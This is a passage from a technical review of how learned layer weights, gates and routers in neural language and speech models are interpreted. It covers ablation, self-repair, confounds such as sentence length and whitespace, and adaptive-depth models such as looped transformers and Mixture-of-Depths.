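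Voice conversion, which makes a recording of one person sound like another, is the most striking case because layers with more weight tended to perform worse. The task model trains on 60 recordings of the target speaker and then converts recordings of people it has never heard. Information about the speaker's voice can help during training, when that voice is the target, but with a new speaker it describes the wrong voice and leaks into the result. This probably explains the negative correlation, and it supports de Vries and colleagues' warning that a probe tunes its layer weights only on training data.

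The weights that training finds aren't always good for performance either. A scalar mix can match any single layer by putting nearly all its weight there, so with ideal weights it should never do much worse than the best layer. But for voice conversion with HuBERT Large, the mix had an error of 7.22, while the best single layer had 7.06. In *VARAN*, Diatlova, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) report a larger gap in speech recognition. With Data2vec Large, a learned mix got 34.4% of words wrong, compared with 27.1% for the last layer alone. They also adapted the speech model during training, so the mix may not be the only cause.

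Part of the mismatch would remain even if it did, because a layer's performance alone differs from its value in a combination. Suppose layers 10 and 11 each identify 90% of speakers and make the same mistakes, while layer 3 identifies only 60% but gets many of the speakers they miss. A good mix might give layer 3 more weight than layer 11, even though layer 11 does far better alone. The weights could therefore represent the mix accurately and still correlate poorly with single-layer performance. But a low correlation does show that they are the wrong tool for finding where a model stores information, which is what researchers usually want from them.

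Later work on speech hasn't settled the matter. Diatlova and colleagues repeat in their survey that learned weights don't correlate with layer performance, but they don't test it again. *TS-SUPERB* (2025), a benchmark for picking out one speaker from a mixture of voices, still treats the weights as the layers' contributions. It reports that the weights for speech recognition peak at layer 10 and infers that the top layers encode semantic information. This wouldn't follow even if the weights measured contribution perfectly, because recognizing words may depend more on their sounds than on their meaning.

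### A newer test on Llama and Qwen

The closest recent test for language models is in *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026). *Shared Doubt* trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to predict whether the model's answer to a question was correct. Each probe combines all layers in a scalar mix and applies a linear classifier to the result. The paper trained each probe in one language and tested it in others.

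To find out which layers the probe relied on, they removed three neighboring layers at a time and rescaled the remaining weights, much as Javadov did. In a second test, they kept all the weights but shuffled the three layers' contributions between examples, so the contributions no longer matched the question. Layers with more weight tended to matter more, especially for separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Removing middle layers did the most damage.

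They then trained probes with all layer weights fixed and equal. These did about as well as the probes with learned weights, and removing middle layers still hurt them most. The effects of removing each layer had a rank correlation of at least 0.92 between the two kinds of probe in every setting. The equal-weight probes relied much more on some layers than on others, which is probably the clearest demonstration that a layer's weight and its importance are different things. The classifier after the mix can favor the directions in which middle layers carry useful information, even when all layers have equal weight.

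Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that the importance of the middle layers is a property of the hidden states, not of the learned weights. This conclusion is useful to anyone who wants to locate information in a model, but the evidence for it comes from the ablation, and the weights add little. The weights also varied more between random seeds than between training languages. In some cases, removing later layers improved the probe's performance on new languages, probably because the probe had learned something specific to the training language from them. Softmax weights are always positive, so a chart of them can't distinguish a layer that helps from one that hurts.

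### Different standards for what matters

These studies can seem to contradict one another because they compare layer weights with different things:

| Study | Where the weights are | What they are compared with | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javadov | Inside the forward pass | Effect of removing a source from sublayers' inputs | Information that other sources can replace |
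| Vessio | Output head | Effect of removing a layer from the final sum | How later layers depend on earlier ones |
| Yang and colleagues | Probe | Performance of each layer alone | What a layer adds to the others |
| Kyriakou and colleagues | Probe | Effect of removing layers from the probe | Whether the language model uses the information |

Only Javadov's test directly addresses whether a language model's behavior depends on a weighted route. Removing layers from a probe of Llama changes the probe's prediction but not Llama's answer. Vessio tests the model that makes the prediction, but only its last step. Agreement is best there, as one would expect, because only the classifier comes between the weighted sum and the output. In Javadov's model, each weight affects a sublayer's input, and its effect then passes through many more sublayers.

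The standard for judging layer weights should depend on the claim. To choose one layer for a speaker-identification system, someone needs to know how well each layer performs on its own. A claim that a model used its early layers to answer a question needs evidence of what happens to the answer without those layers.

### Contributions that ablation can hide

Ablation has its own weakness, because the rest of the network can compensate for the missing part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in Chinchilla 7B, a language model. When the researchers removed one attention layer, another attention layer increased its effect. They had not expected this, because the model was trained without randomly switching off parts of the network.

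Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair, which is how much the rest of a network compensates when an individual attention head is removed. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the score of the correct next token without going through later components. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Removing a head sometimes raised the score.

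Normalization produces part of this effect without any other component taking over. Removing a head tends to shorten the final hidden state, so normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how removing important attention heads can have little effect because other heads compensate. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", and three heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, help the model predict it. The model normally scores "Mary" 2.57 points above "John". Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

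The backups are also easy to overlook, because removing them has little effect while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect as an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each component's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads. If the effect grows, the component is probably a backup.

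Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on after an ablation is often a component that was already active. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal. The researchers weakened these neurons' signal step by step instead of deleting the neurons. Of 81 later components, 52 opposed the signal in the intact model and 16 reinforced it. As the signal weakened, the opposition from the 52 faded roughly in proportion.

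For example, suppose a source adds 3 to the score of an answer and a later layer subtracts 1 in response. Removing the source also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2. The ablation understates the source's direct contribution, even though no other component has replaced it. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that common forms of ablation, such as setting a component to zero or to its average, remove different amounts of signal, so two careful ablations of the same source can lower the score by different amounts.

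Javadov's results suggest that sources can substitute for one another. Removing the current source, the previous block and the older blocks separately worsens performance by 4.17, 0.08 and 1.80, a total of 6.05, while removing all three at once worsens it by 24.98. With one group missing, a sublayer can still use earlier layers' output through the others, but with all three missing, it receives only the word embedding. In the control, removing the current source from the MLPs alone worsens performance by 8.82, but removing it from both kinds of sublayer worsens it by only 8.24. Ablation effects therefore can't be treated as separate amounts that add up to the model's performance.

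Compensation could therefore explain why the previous block seemed not to matter. One could test this with Gong and colleagues' method by removing the older blocks first and then checking whether removing the previous block hurts performance more than it did before. But compensation normally makes a source look less important than it is, so it doesn't explain why removing the embedding hurt performance so much in the MLPs, where its weight was fairly modest. It is also irrelevant to the speech results, because Yang and colleagues tested each layer alone instead of removing it from a working combination.

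*The Hydra Effect* raises the question of which component is responsible for an output when one normally produces it and another can replace it. For layer weights, the answer depends on whether the claim is that the model used a layer or that it needed it. Suppose a model that screens job applications gets a fact from an early layer, and a later layer would supply the same fact if the early one were missing. The model used the early layer for that decision but didn't need it. If ablating the early layer has little effect, that refutes only the claim of need. To establish use, researchers have to trace what the early layer contributed while the model was intact, and a layer weight is only one part of that calculation.

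## What a change in the weights can and cannot show

Many claims about layer weights are based on how the weights change. A researcher finds that they move toward higher layers for harder sentences, another task, another language or a later point in training, and concludes that the model is working at a more abstract level.

Comparing two sets of weights does avoid some problems. If layer 5 always gets extra weight because its vectors are short, the extra weight is there in both conditions and mostly cancels out. But this only works for things that stay the same, and usually several things change at once:

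| Comparison | What else can change |
|---|---|
| Easy and hard sentences in one model | Sentence length, vocabulary, the lengths of the vectors |
| Two tasks, with a probe for each | The probe, the labels, the amount of training data |
| Two languages in one model | How text splits into tokens, how much of each language the model has seen |
| Two models | Nearly everything |
| Two checkpoints (copies saved during training) | What every layer does |

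### Competition in the softmax

Suppose three layers have equal scores, and then the score of layer 1 rises by 1. The weights change as follows:

$$(0.333,\ 0.333,\ 0.333) \rightarrow (0.576,\ 0.212,\ 0.212).$$

Nothing about layers 2 and 3 has changed, but someone tracking only layer 3 would report that the model now relies on it less.

Weight can also move toward higher layers without those layers becoming more useful. If the score of layer 1 falls by 1 instead, the weights become 0.155, 0.422 and 0.422, and the center of gravity rises from 2.0 to 2.27. De Vries and colleagues may have seen a similar effect. For most tasks, their probes put less weight on the embedding layer of multilingual BERT than on that of the Dutch BERTje. They suggest that multilingual BERT's word pieces are more ambiguous because many languages share them. If so, the higher layers gained weight because the embedding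 was less informative, not because the task needed more abstraction.

Ratios between weights are easier to interpret than the weights themselves, because the ratio for two layers depends only on their own scores:

$$\frac{s_j}{s_k} = \exp(a_j - a_k).$$

In both examples the ratio between layers 2 and 3 stays at 1, so only layer 1 has moved relative to the others. But the ratios can't show whether layer 1's score changed or the other two did, because adding 1 to the score of layer 1 gives the same weights as subtracting 1 from the scores of layers 2 and 3. Finding out whether layer 1 became more useful or the others became less useful requires a measurement that doesn't involve the softmax, such as how well each layer performs alone.

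### When the layers change too

A layer's weight can change just to compensate for its vectors becoming longer or shorter between the two conditions, as in the earlier rescaling example. Comparing weighted norms in both conditions would detect this, but not a change in what the layer computes, which is the main difficulty with comparing checkpoints.

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) followed BERT models through two million training steps. They trained probes with learned layer weights on nine tasks, from part of speech to entailment, for five random seeds. The center of gravity of these weights moved into the lower half of the network between steps 100 and 1,000, then rose until about step 10,000. The tasks separated by depth only later, when topic classification moved to lower layers and sentiment and entailment moved to higher ones.

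The climb more likely reflects how much useful context the middle layers had begun to provide than a model becoming more abstract, because it happened for tasks as different as part of speech and entailment. Even the untrained networks had a center of gravity for every task, and probes on them scored above 60% on part of speech and coreference, probably by memorizing words. The later separation is better evidence of an order among tasks, because it is a difference between tasks within the same checkpoint. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues still describe their study as correlational and recommend interventions for anyone interested in a particular task.

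The centers of gravity varied little between seeds, but the directions that the probes used differed by more than 80 degrees, where 90 would mean no overlap. Two training runs can therefore have the same shift in depth while representing the information quite differently.

Other patterns don't repeat with a second seed. In *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) trained a small English-German model in which a router sends each token to a few of eight experts. They measured how much the routing reveals about whether a word is an example of lexical, grammatical or syntactic knowledge. When they mixed the two languages from the start of training, the value in layer 5 was 0.646 for English and 0.112 for German. With a second seed, it was 0.078 for English and 0.213 for German. The first run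 alone would have suggested that the model organizes English by linguistic category much more than it does German. With both seeds, the association was stronger in the middle of the network than in the last routed layer.

*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) already reported that, on average, 40–60% of a model's most important interpretable units differ between seeds.

Later layers can also adapt to a new mixture, both during training and while the model is running. Besides the compensation described earlier, *The Hydra Effect* found that late MLPs lower the score of the most likely next token. If a shift in the weights made an early layer raise that score by twice as much, these MLPs might lower it more and leave the output nearly unchanged. A large shift in the weights therefore doesn't guarantee a large change in behavior.

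### More steps or more abstraction

Harder inputs may need more layers without needing more abstract information. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short family stories. In an easy story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's". Harder stories require the model to combine up to ten relations, which adds steps but doesn't change the kind of information it needs.

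They read a prediction from every layer. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on easy stories began to rise several layers before accuracy on hard ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. By contrast, activation patching showed that models generally started combining information across words in *earlier* layers when the chains were longer. Fine-tuning on the task made the models' use of depth more clearly adaptive.

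The study shows why a shift toward higher layers for harder sentences is ambiguous, though it doesn't involve layer weights. If depth-routing weights moved upward for ten-step stories, the extra steps would be enough to explain it. A downward move could also reflect more work, because the model may have to start earlier.

### A gate that seems to track syntactic depth

In a hypothetical example, a researcher studies a gate that opens wider for sentences with more complicated syntax. The researcher measures syntactic depth as the number of clauses nested inside one another, counting the main clause. Over thousands of sentences, the correlation between the gate and depth is 0.72, and the researcher concludes that the gated pathway handles nested structure.

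Suppose the gate depends only on sentence length, with an average value of 0.10 plus 0.02 for every word. Deeply nested sentences tend to be longer, so the gate also rises with depth. This is a familiar problem in probing. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) tests whether sentence vectors encode the depth of a syntax tree, and it uses specially sampled sentences because depth and length are naturally correlated.

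Matched sentences separate the two explanations:

| Sentence | Words | Depth | Average gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl dropped the vase. | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| The girl dropped the vase, the cup, the plate and the bowl. | 12 | 1 | 0.34 |
| The girl who dropped the vase that her brother bought was sorry. | 12 | 3 | 0.34 |

Between the first and second sentences, only length changes much, and the gate rises. Between the second and third, depth triples and the gate stays the same. A real gate would be noisy, so a researcher would need many such pairs.

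With ordinary text, one can control for length statistically. Suppose the gate's correlation with length is 0.9 and the correlation between depth and length is 0.8. The partial correlation, which is what remains between gate and depth after accounting for length, is

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.9 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.9^2)(1 - 0.8^2)}} = 0.$$

This calculation assumes that the relationships are linear. If the gate leveled off for long sentences, depth could still seem to matter after the correction, so matched pairs are safer.

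Shuffling the labels can expose the problem too, but the obvious way of doing it doesn't. If the researcher reassigns the depth labels at random among all sentences, the correlation drops to about zero. This seems to confirm the finding but only rules out chance. The useful version shuffles depth labels only among sentences of the same length. The correlation then stays near 0.72, which means that knowing a sentence's actual depth adds nothing to knowing its length. (Control tasks for probes also use random labels, but to measure memorization.)

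Even a gate that passed all three tests might not track depth. The third sentence contains "who" and "that", and the gate might open for those words instead. The researcher could test pairs with the same nesting but fewer of these words, because English speakers can drop "that", as in "the vase her brother bought".

### Confounds in published results

Researchers have used gates to measure syntactic depth. In an LSTM, forget gates set how much of its memory the network discards at each word. One design, the ON-LSTM, forces these gates to act in a fixed order, so that more forgetting should correspond to the end of a larger phrase. An algorithm then turned the amount of forgetting into syntax trees, which agreed fairly well with human annotations.

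In *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019) applied the same algorithm to an ordinary LSTM by adding up its forget gates. The trees scored 47.0 on a standard test set, against 47.7 for the ON-LSTM, so the special gates made little difference on that test. Dyer et al. also proved that the algorithm can't produce some valid trees and showed that it is biased toward trees that branch to the right, as English tends to. A version with the opposite bias scored only 33.8 with the same LSTM's gates, which means some of the apparent syntax came from the algorithm.

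Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* that ablations can have the same kind of problem. They disturbed either the first or the last third of a model's layers by moving each layer's output 20% of the way toward its average. They then measured accuracy at predicting the token three positions ahead, in solutions to math problems and in Wikipedia text. To compare the two groups, they took the extra damage to math from disturbing the early layers and subtracted the extra damage from disturbing the late ones. The result was positive in all five models, which suggests that early layers specialize in math.

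The effect came from whitespace, which made up 8.1% of the tokens Qwen2.5-7B had to predict in the math text but only 2.5% in the Wikipedia text. Disturbing the late layers made the three models that Li and colleagues examined most closely predict a single space at 70% to 91% of positions in the math text. Their accuracy on whitespace there rose from about 2% to at least 79%, which made the late layers look less important for math. Leaving out whitespace changed the overall effect for Qwen2.5-7B from 2.5 to −2.5 percentage points. Repeating the experiment in more models didn't fix this, because the same difference between the texts affected all of them.

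Gopinath and colleagues' study shows why a comparison with shuffled labels isn't enough to establish that a router has learned linguistic categories. In the model that learned English first, routing in layer 5 had a mutual information of 0.115 with the categories, compared with an average of 0.0003 when the labels were shuffled. But a router that kept its untrained settings reached 0.027, about a quarter of the trained router's value. The categories contain different words, such as irregular verbs in one and subordinating conjunctions in another, so even an untrained router can route them differently. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully separated linguistic category from word frequency and part of speech. They also didn't intervene on the routing.

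### One weight, several properties

A weight may follow several properties, not just one. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that a typical expert router just multiplies the hidden state by a matrix. Similar hidden states therefore get similar routing, whatever makes them similar. Different hidden states can also get similar routing if they differ in directions that the router ignores.

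The scores in Attention Residuals work in much the same way. Suppose a normalized source contains one direction $d_1$ for sentence length and another, $d_2$, for syntactic depth, in amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its score with the query $q$ is then

$$q \cdot (x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2) = x_1\,(q \cdot d_1) + x_2\,(q \cdot d_2).$$

Both properties affect the score unless one of the directions is perpendicular to the query. A hidden state contains thousands of properties, so it would be surprising if only one affected it.

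Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, provide direct evidence from expert routers. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a few active features out of tens of thousands, each ideally representing something recognizable. For each expert in a layer, they took the 20 features that best predict whether the router will choose it and grouped them by meaning. The features of an expert with one topic would form one group, while random features would form about 16.6. Experts averaged 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, so an expert's features are more closely related than random ones but far from a single topic. One expert responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

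Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering much. Training also rewards routers for using all experts about equally, which spreads the tokens of any one topic over many experts.

They then had a language model write a description of each expert from its features, and a second model used the description to predict when the expert would be active. The average F1 was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE-1B-7B, compared with 0.26 for always guessing "active". So even descriptions that combine dozens of features only partly capture routing, though some of the errors may come from the autoencoders.

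Routing can be easier to interpret when the units are very small. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports clear individual meanings for the simplest possible experts, which each read one direction and write one. A model has perhaps a few dozen layers, and each does far more than one of these experts, so a layer weight is even less likely than an expert's weight to follow a single property.

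### Memory gates in a sentence-level model

Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, draw conclusions from how gates change during training. Their Thought Gestalt model predicts one sentence at a time. It compresses each finished sentence into a single vector and keeps up to 40 of these vectors in a memory. Six of its 12 layers read from the memory, and each has a gate $g$ that scales what it reads, $m$, before adding it to the hidden state:

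$$h_{\text{new}} = h + g\,m.$$

The gates don't share a softmax, so competition can't explain changes in them.

In three runs that differed in model size or amount of data, all the gates grew quickly at first and then more slowly, and they were larger in deeper layers. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland infer that the model gives memory more weight once the sentence vectors become informative. They also suggest that deeper layers rely more on memory while lower layers stay closer to the current sentence.

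Borazjanizadeh and McClelland support the importance of memory with an ablation. Normally, errors in predicting later sentences help train the vectors for earlier ones. Cutting this connection raised perplexity from 29.8 to 35.0, worse than the 30.9 of a comparable GPT-2 trained on the same text. This is good evidence that the model needs well-trained sentence vectors. But the model gets information about earlier sentences only through those vectors, so it would have to rely on them whatever values the gates had. The ablation also affects the whole memory at once, so it can't show which layers depend on it. Showing that would require turning off the gates one at a time in the trained model, which Borazjanizadeh and McClelland don't report doing.

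The larger gates in deeper layers may have a simpler explanation. Hidden states tend to grow longer with depth, so a deeper layer needs a larger gate to have the same relative effect. Suppose the vector read from memory has length 2 in both layer 4 and layer 12, while the hidden state has length 10 in layer 4 and 30 in layer 12. A gate of 1 in layer 4 then adds a vector 20% as long as that layer's hidden state, while a gate of 1.5 in layer 12 adds a vector only 10% as long as the hidden state there.

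*Flamingo* (2022) describes a model that feeds images into a frozen language model through gated layers, and reports the same two trends. It warns against strong conclusions because the scale of the activations before gating may also vary with depth. Gates on images and gates on sentences both grow with depth, which is a reason to suspect a more general cause than a preference for sentence-level meaning.

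Small gates in the lower layers don't show that those layers work only with the current sentence. The model also places the previous sentence's vector at the start of the current sentence, where the lower layers can read it through ordinary, ungated attention.

The training setup changed while the gates were growing. Passages were at first limited to 30 sentences, and the limit rose by 12 every five epochs. Because the memory was empty at the start of each passage, the average number of stored sentences in a full-length passage would be 14.5 at first, 20.5 after the first increase and 24.8 after the second. Early in training, the researchers also increased the share of words they randomly hid in the current sentence, to encourage the use of memory. Either change could make the gates grow. The researchers trained one version with a constant passage length, so plotting its gates would be an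 easy way to test whether longer passages explain the growth.

It is also unclear whether using memory more means more abstraction. A sentence vector could supply a name or a topic word instead of a thought. Replacing sentences with arbitrary 25-token chunks raised perplexity from 23.2 to 24.7 in the largest data setting, so sentences seem to be useful units. But if the gates also grow with arbitrary chunks, their growth isn't specific to sentence-level meaning.

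### An experiment that would justify a claim about levels

Subject-verb agreement is a good test of the claim that, in a model with depth routing, a high weight on a particular layer's update reflects the use of syntax. A model needs the structure of the phrase to choose "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", the earlier example, but after "the keys to the cabinets" it can choose correctly from the nearest noun.

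The experiment would have four parts:

1. A prediction made in advance. Before seeing the test results, the researchers write down how much more weight the layer should get in the first kind of sentence, and which behavior should change when they alter that weight. The relevant layer may differ between training runs, so they also need a rule for choosing it, such as taking the layer with the largest difference on a separate set of sentences.
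2. Matched inputs. Each pair differs only in whether the nearest noun is singular or plural. Half the pairs have a singular subject, so that a layer that simply favors plural verbs can't pass.
3. Several seeds. The researchers train at least five models and report all of them, including any that don't fit.
4. An intervention. They lower the weight in steps. Accuracy should fall on "the keys to the cabinet" but not on "the keys to the cabinets", and tests of word meaning and general text prediction should hardly change.

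Softmax weights sum to 1, so reducing one layer's weight raises the others. The researchers should therefore run the intervention both with this increase and with the other weights held at their original values. If the model's answers change only when the other weights rise, the extra weight on those layers may be the cause. The researchers should also reduce another layer's contribution by the same amount to check that the effect is specific to the chosen layer.

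Li and colleagues provide a partial example of the first step. They built a test that uses only the tokenizer to predict which pairs of texts will produce misleading results, and they fixed its rule before measuring any interventions. But they chose the cutoffs for success after seeing some results, so they describe their evaluation as exploratory.

The closest existing example of a selective intervention is in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which found experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that the router uses mostly for one language. Blocking the Swahili experts in early layers lowered accuracy on Swahili math problems from 54.8% to 6.8%, while the average for the seven other languages fell by only 1.6 points. Blocking them in the middle layers lowered Swahili accuracy by only 6.8 points. These results are much stronger evidence than a routing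 chart. The chart alone would have been misleading in one respect, because English and Chinese had the most experts of their own, but blocking those in early layers lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points for English and 5.6 for Chinese.

Changing a weight tests whether the model depends on a route, but not what the route carries. To test that, researchers could leave the weight alone and replace the layer's update with the one from "The key to the cabinet". If the model switches from "are" to "is", the update carries the subject's number. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) takes a related approach, using syntactic probes to alter a model's vectors and then checking how its answers change.

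If lowering the weight hurts both kinds of sentence equally, the layer is probably doing something more general than syntax. If nothing changes, the researchers would have to rule out that other routes compensated before concluding that the layer doesn't matter. If the prediction holds in most seeds, they could reasonably say that this route carries syntactic information that the model uses for agreement. They would need separate predictions for other kinds of syntax, such as working out who is leaving in "John promised Mary to leave".

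## Models that choose which layers to run

Some models choose which layers to run instead of weighting them. A skipped layer adds nothing to a token's hidden state, so these models are the strongest case for treating a layer choice as part of how a model produced its output.

In most of these models, the choice of layers shows how much computation a token received, which is different from the level of abstraction the token needed.

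### Stopping early, skipping and looping

A model with early exit can stop before its last layer. For example, it might predict the next token from the hidden state after layer 20 and skip the remaining 12 layers. *SPAR-K* (2026) divides the methods for text into those that train lower layers to give usable predictions and those that exit once an intermediate prediction is confident enough. *TIDE* (2026) trains a small router to decide when to exit, relying on earlier evidence that many tokens' hidden states barely change over the last layers.

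A token can also skip a layer and rejoin the network later. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, add a router to some layers, which computes a score $r$ from each token's hidden state. Only the tokens with the highest scores go through the layer:

$$h_l = \begin{cases} h_{l-1} + r\,u_l & \text{if the token is among the top } k \\ h_{l-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

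In the best version, every second layer had a router that admitted only 256 of 2,048 tokens. Models with random routing did much worse, so it matters which tokens get through. But during training, whether a token gets through depends on how its score compares with the other tokens' scores, much as in a softmax. A token with the same score can pass through a layer in one text and miss it in another where more tokens score higher.

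Looped language models apply the same stack of layers several times, and some learn how many loops each token should get. After loop $t$, a gate gives the probability $\lambda_t$ that the token stops there if it is still running. The probability of stopping at exactly that loop is

$$p_t = \lambda_t\,(1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_{t-1}),$$

and whatever probability is left goes to the last loop. The usual rule stops the token once the running total reaches a threshold, such as 90%. Suppose a model has up to four loops and the first three gates are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The stopping probabilities are 0.50, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, for an average of 1.95 loops. But the total after three loops is only 0.85, so the token runs all four.

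This happens in real models. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained looped models with up to eight loops. In one common design, the gates predicted an average of fewer than four loops, but the models ran 7.6 to 7.9 loops per token under the 90% rule. A chart of the gates' averages would have greatly understated how many loops the models ran.

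A layer that a token skips can still affect later tokens. In *vSkipper* (2026), a system for running models with layer skipping, skipped layers still compute the token's keys and values, so later tokens can attend to it there. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, notes that the released code for Ouro, a looped model with a trained exit gate, runs every loop for every token and only then selects which loop's output to read. In Mixture-of-Depths, by contrast, later tokens can't attend to a token at a layer it skipped. Raposo and colleagues conclude that their routers must learn more than how difficult the current prediction is. A router may send an easy token through a layer so that later tokens can attend to it there.

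### Amount of computation and level of abstraction

The amount of computation seems to depend largely on how predictable the next token is. In a preliminary analysis, Raposo and colleagues found that tokens that went through more layers tended to have less certain predictions. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports a related pattern in models that run every layer. When the next word is a determiner or a preposition, it becomes the top prediction in earlier layers than a noun, verb or adjective does.

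Predictability is enough to explain this, so it need not mean that grammar needs few layers and meaning needs many. A model might use only a few layers to complete "Paris is the capital of", which takes knowledge of the world, and many to choose between "is" and "are" after a long subject with several nouns, which takes only grammar.

*Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) provides a clearer counterexample, using character-level models. The routers reduced computation most for spaces, punctuation and predictable characters, and less for characters in the middle of content words. Spelling a word involves word form, the lowest level of abstraction, yet it received relatively more computation. The routers also stopped earlier on copying a sequence than on sorting one, though neither task involves a linguistic level. The models had only 5 to 6 million parameters,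 and the analysis by type of character was informal.

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Recursions*, use a router that gives each token one, two or three loops. They conclude from an example passage that the number of loops reflects a token's "semantic importance". "People" and "Drugs" got three loops, which fits that interpretation. But function words such as "and" got two, while words of moderate importance typically got one, which doesn't. A decoder also uses the computation at each position to predict the next token, so the three loops at "Drugs" may have more to do with predicting the word that follows than with "Drugs" itself.

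The design also limits what depth can show about a whole text. During training, every token runs the first loop, two thirds run the second and one third run the third, so the average is two loops per token whether the text is a nursery rhyme or a legal contract.

Averages can differ between two texts simply because the texts contain different mixes of tokens. Li and colleagues traced an apparent specialization of early layers to whitespace, and they recommend breaking such comparisons down by token type and repeating them with the same mix of tokens in both texts. This applies to exit depths too, because if spaces exit early, a text with more of them will seem to need fewer layers even when the model runs the same number of layers for every word.

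Looping makes it even harder to connect depth to a level of abstraction, because the second loop uses the same layers as the first. In examples from *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026), extra loops strengthened copying of nearby text in one case, resolved an ambiguous meaning in another and improved the choice of syntactic category in a third. In a fourth, they replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one.

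The layers a model can skip aren't a good guide to the level of abstraction it uses either. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) looks for better paths through pretrained models by skipping and repeating layers. In the smaller models without instruction tuning, the skipped layers were concentrated in the middle, where abstract information is easiest to decode with probes in other decoders. These models probably still used abstract information and could skip a few middle layers because neighboring ones do similar work. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones had more dispersed patterns.

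### What determines the depth

Exit depth also depends on training choices unrelated to the text. Wu and colleagues trained versions that scored the prediction after every loop and included a penalty favoring early stops. With a weak penalty, tokens ran more than six of eight loops, even though they stopped once the running total reached 5%. With a penalty ten times as strong, they ran about three loops, despite a higher threshold of 30%.

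In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) point out that the gate's probabilities usually determine how much each loop's error counts during training, as well as when the model stops. A loop that the gate rarely chooses gets little training, which makes it a worse place to stop. Popescu and colleagues found that simple rules, such as stopping once the model is confident enough, often did as well as learned gates or better. These comparisons depend on how researchers set the thresholds, though. On the same test questions, Pagadala found that a trained probe saved 5.3 percentage points more of the loops than Ouro's gate under one method of choosing thresholds and 2.2 points less under another.

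Gates can also be a poor measure of how much computation a token needed. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight looped models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. In six of them, 76% to 89% of answer tokens had reached their final top prediction after the first loop. Ouro's gate didn't signal a stop until 3.2 to 4.1 loops after that point. Harder math problems barely changed how the predictions developed from loop to loop, possibly because a model can handle a harder problem by writing more steps while each token stays about as easy.

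To test whether it matters which tokens get the extra loops, Wu and colleagues shuffled the chosen depths among tokens, keeping the total computation the same. The loss of their smallest model rose by 0.008 bits per byte, which removed about two fifths of its lead over a model without a gate. So the gate's choices carried useful information about individual tokens, but most of the lead did not depend on which tokens got the extra loops.

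*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) found that letting Ouro's gate choose the number of loops beats using a fixed number on grade-school math at every average depth. But this comparison can't separate the value of choosing well from the value of having a mix of depths. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) instead compares the gate with assigning the same mix of depths to questions at random. The gate scored higher only once, with 88% against 86.1%, and with 50 test questions that difference could easily be chance. This second test also chose one depth for each question, not for each token.

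### Library of Layers

In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) let a model choose the order of its layers. At each step, a router picks one layer from a shared library. With three layers and three steps, the model might run layer 1, layer 3, then layer 1 again, skipping layer 2. The 360-million-parameter models run four ordinary layers, then 16 routed steps, then four more ordinary layers.

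The router chooses for a window of tokens at a time, usually 128. At each step, it

1. averages the hidden states within each earlier window and then averages those results,
2. converts this average into a probability for every layer in the library, using a linear function and a softmax, and
3. runs the layer with the highest probability (after an adjustment that keeps the use of layers balanced).

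The first window has no earlier text, so its router uses the first token and a learned vector for that step. If the chosen layer $E$ has probability $\alpha$, the hidden states change from $h$ to

$$h + \alpha\,(E(h) - h).$$

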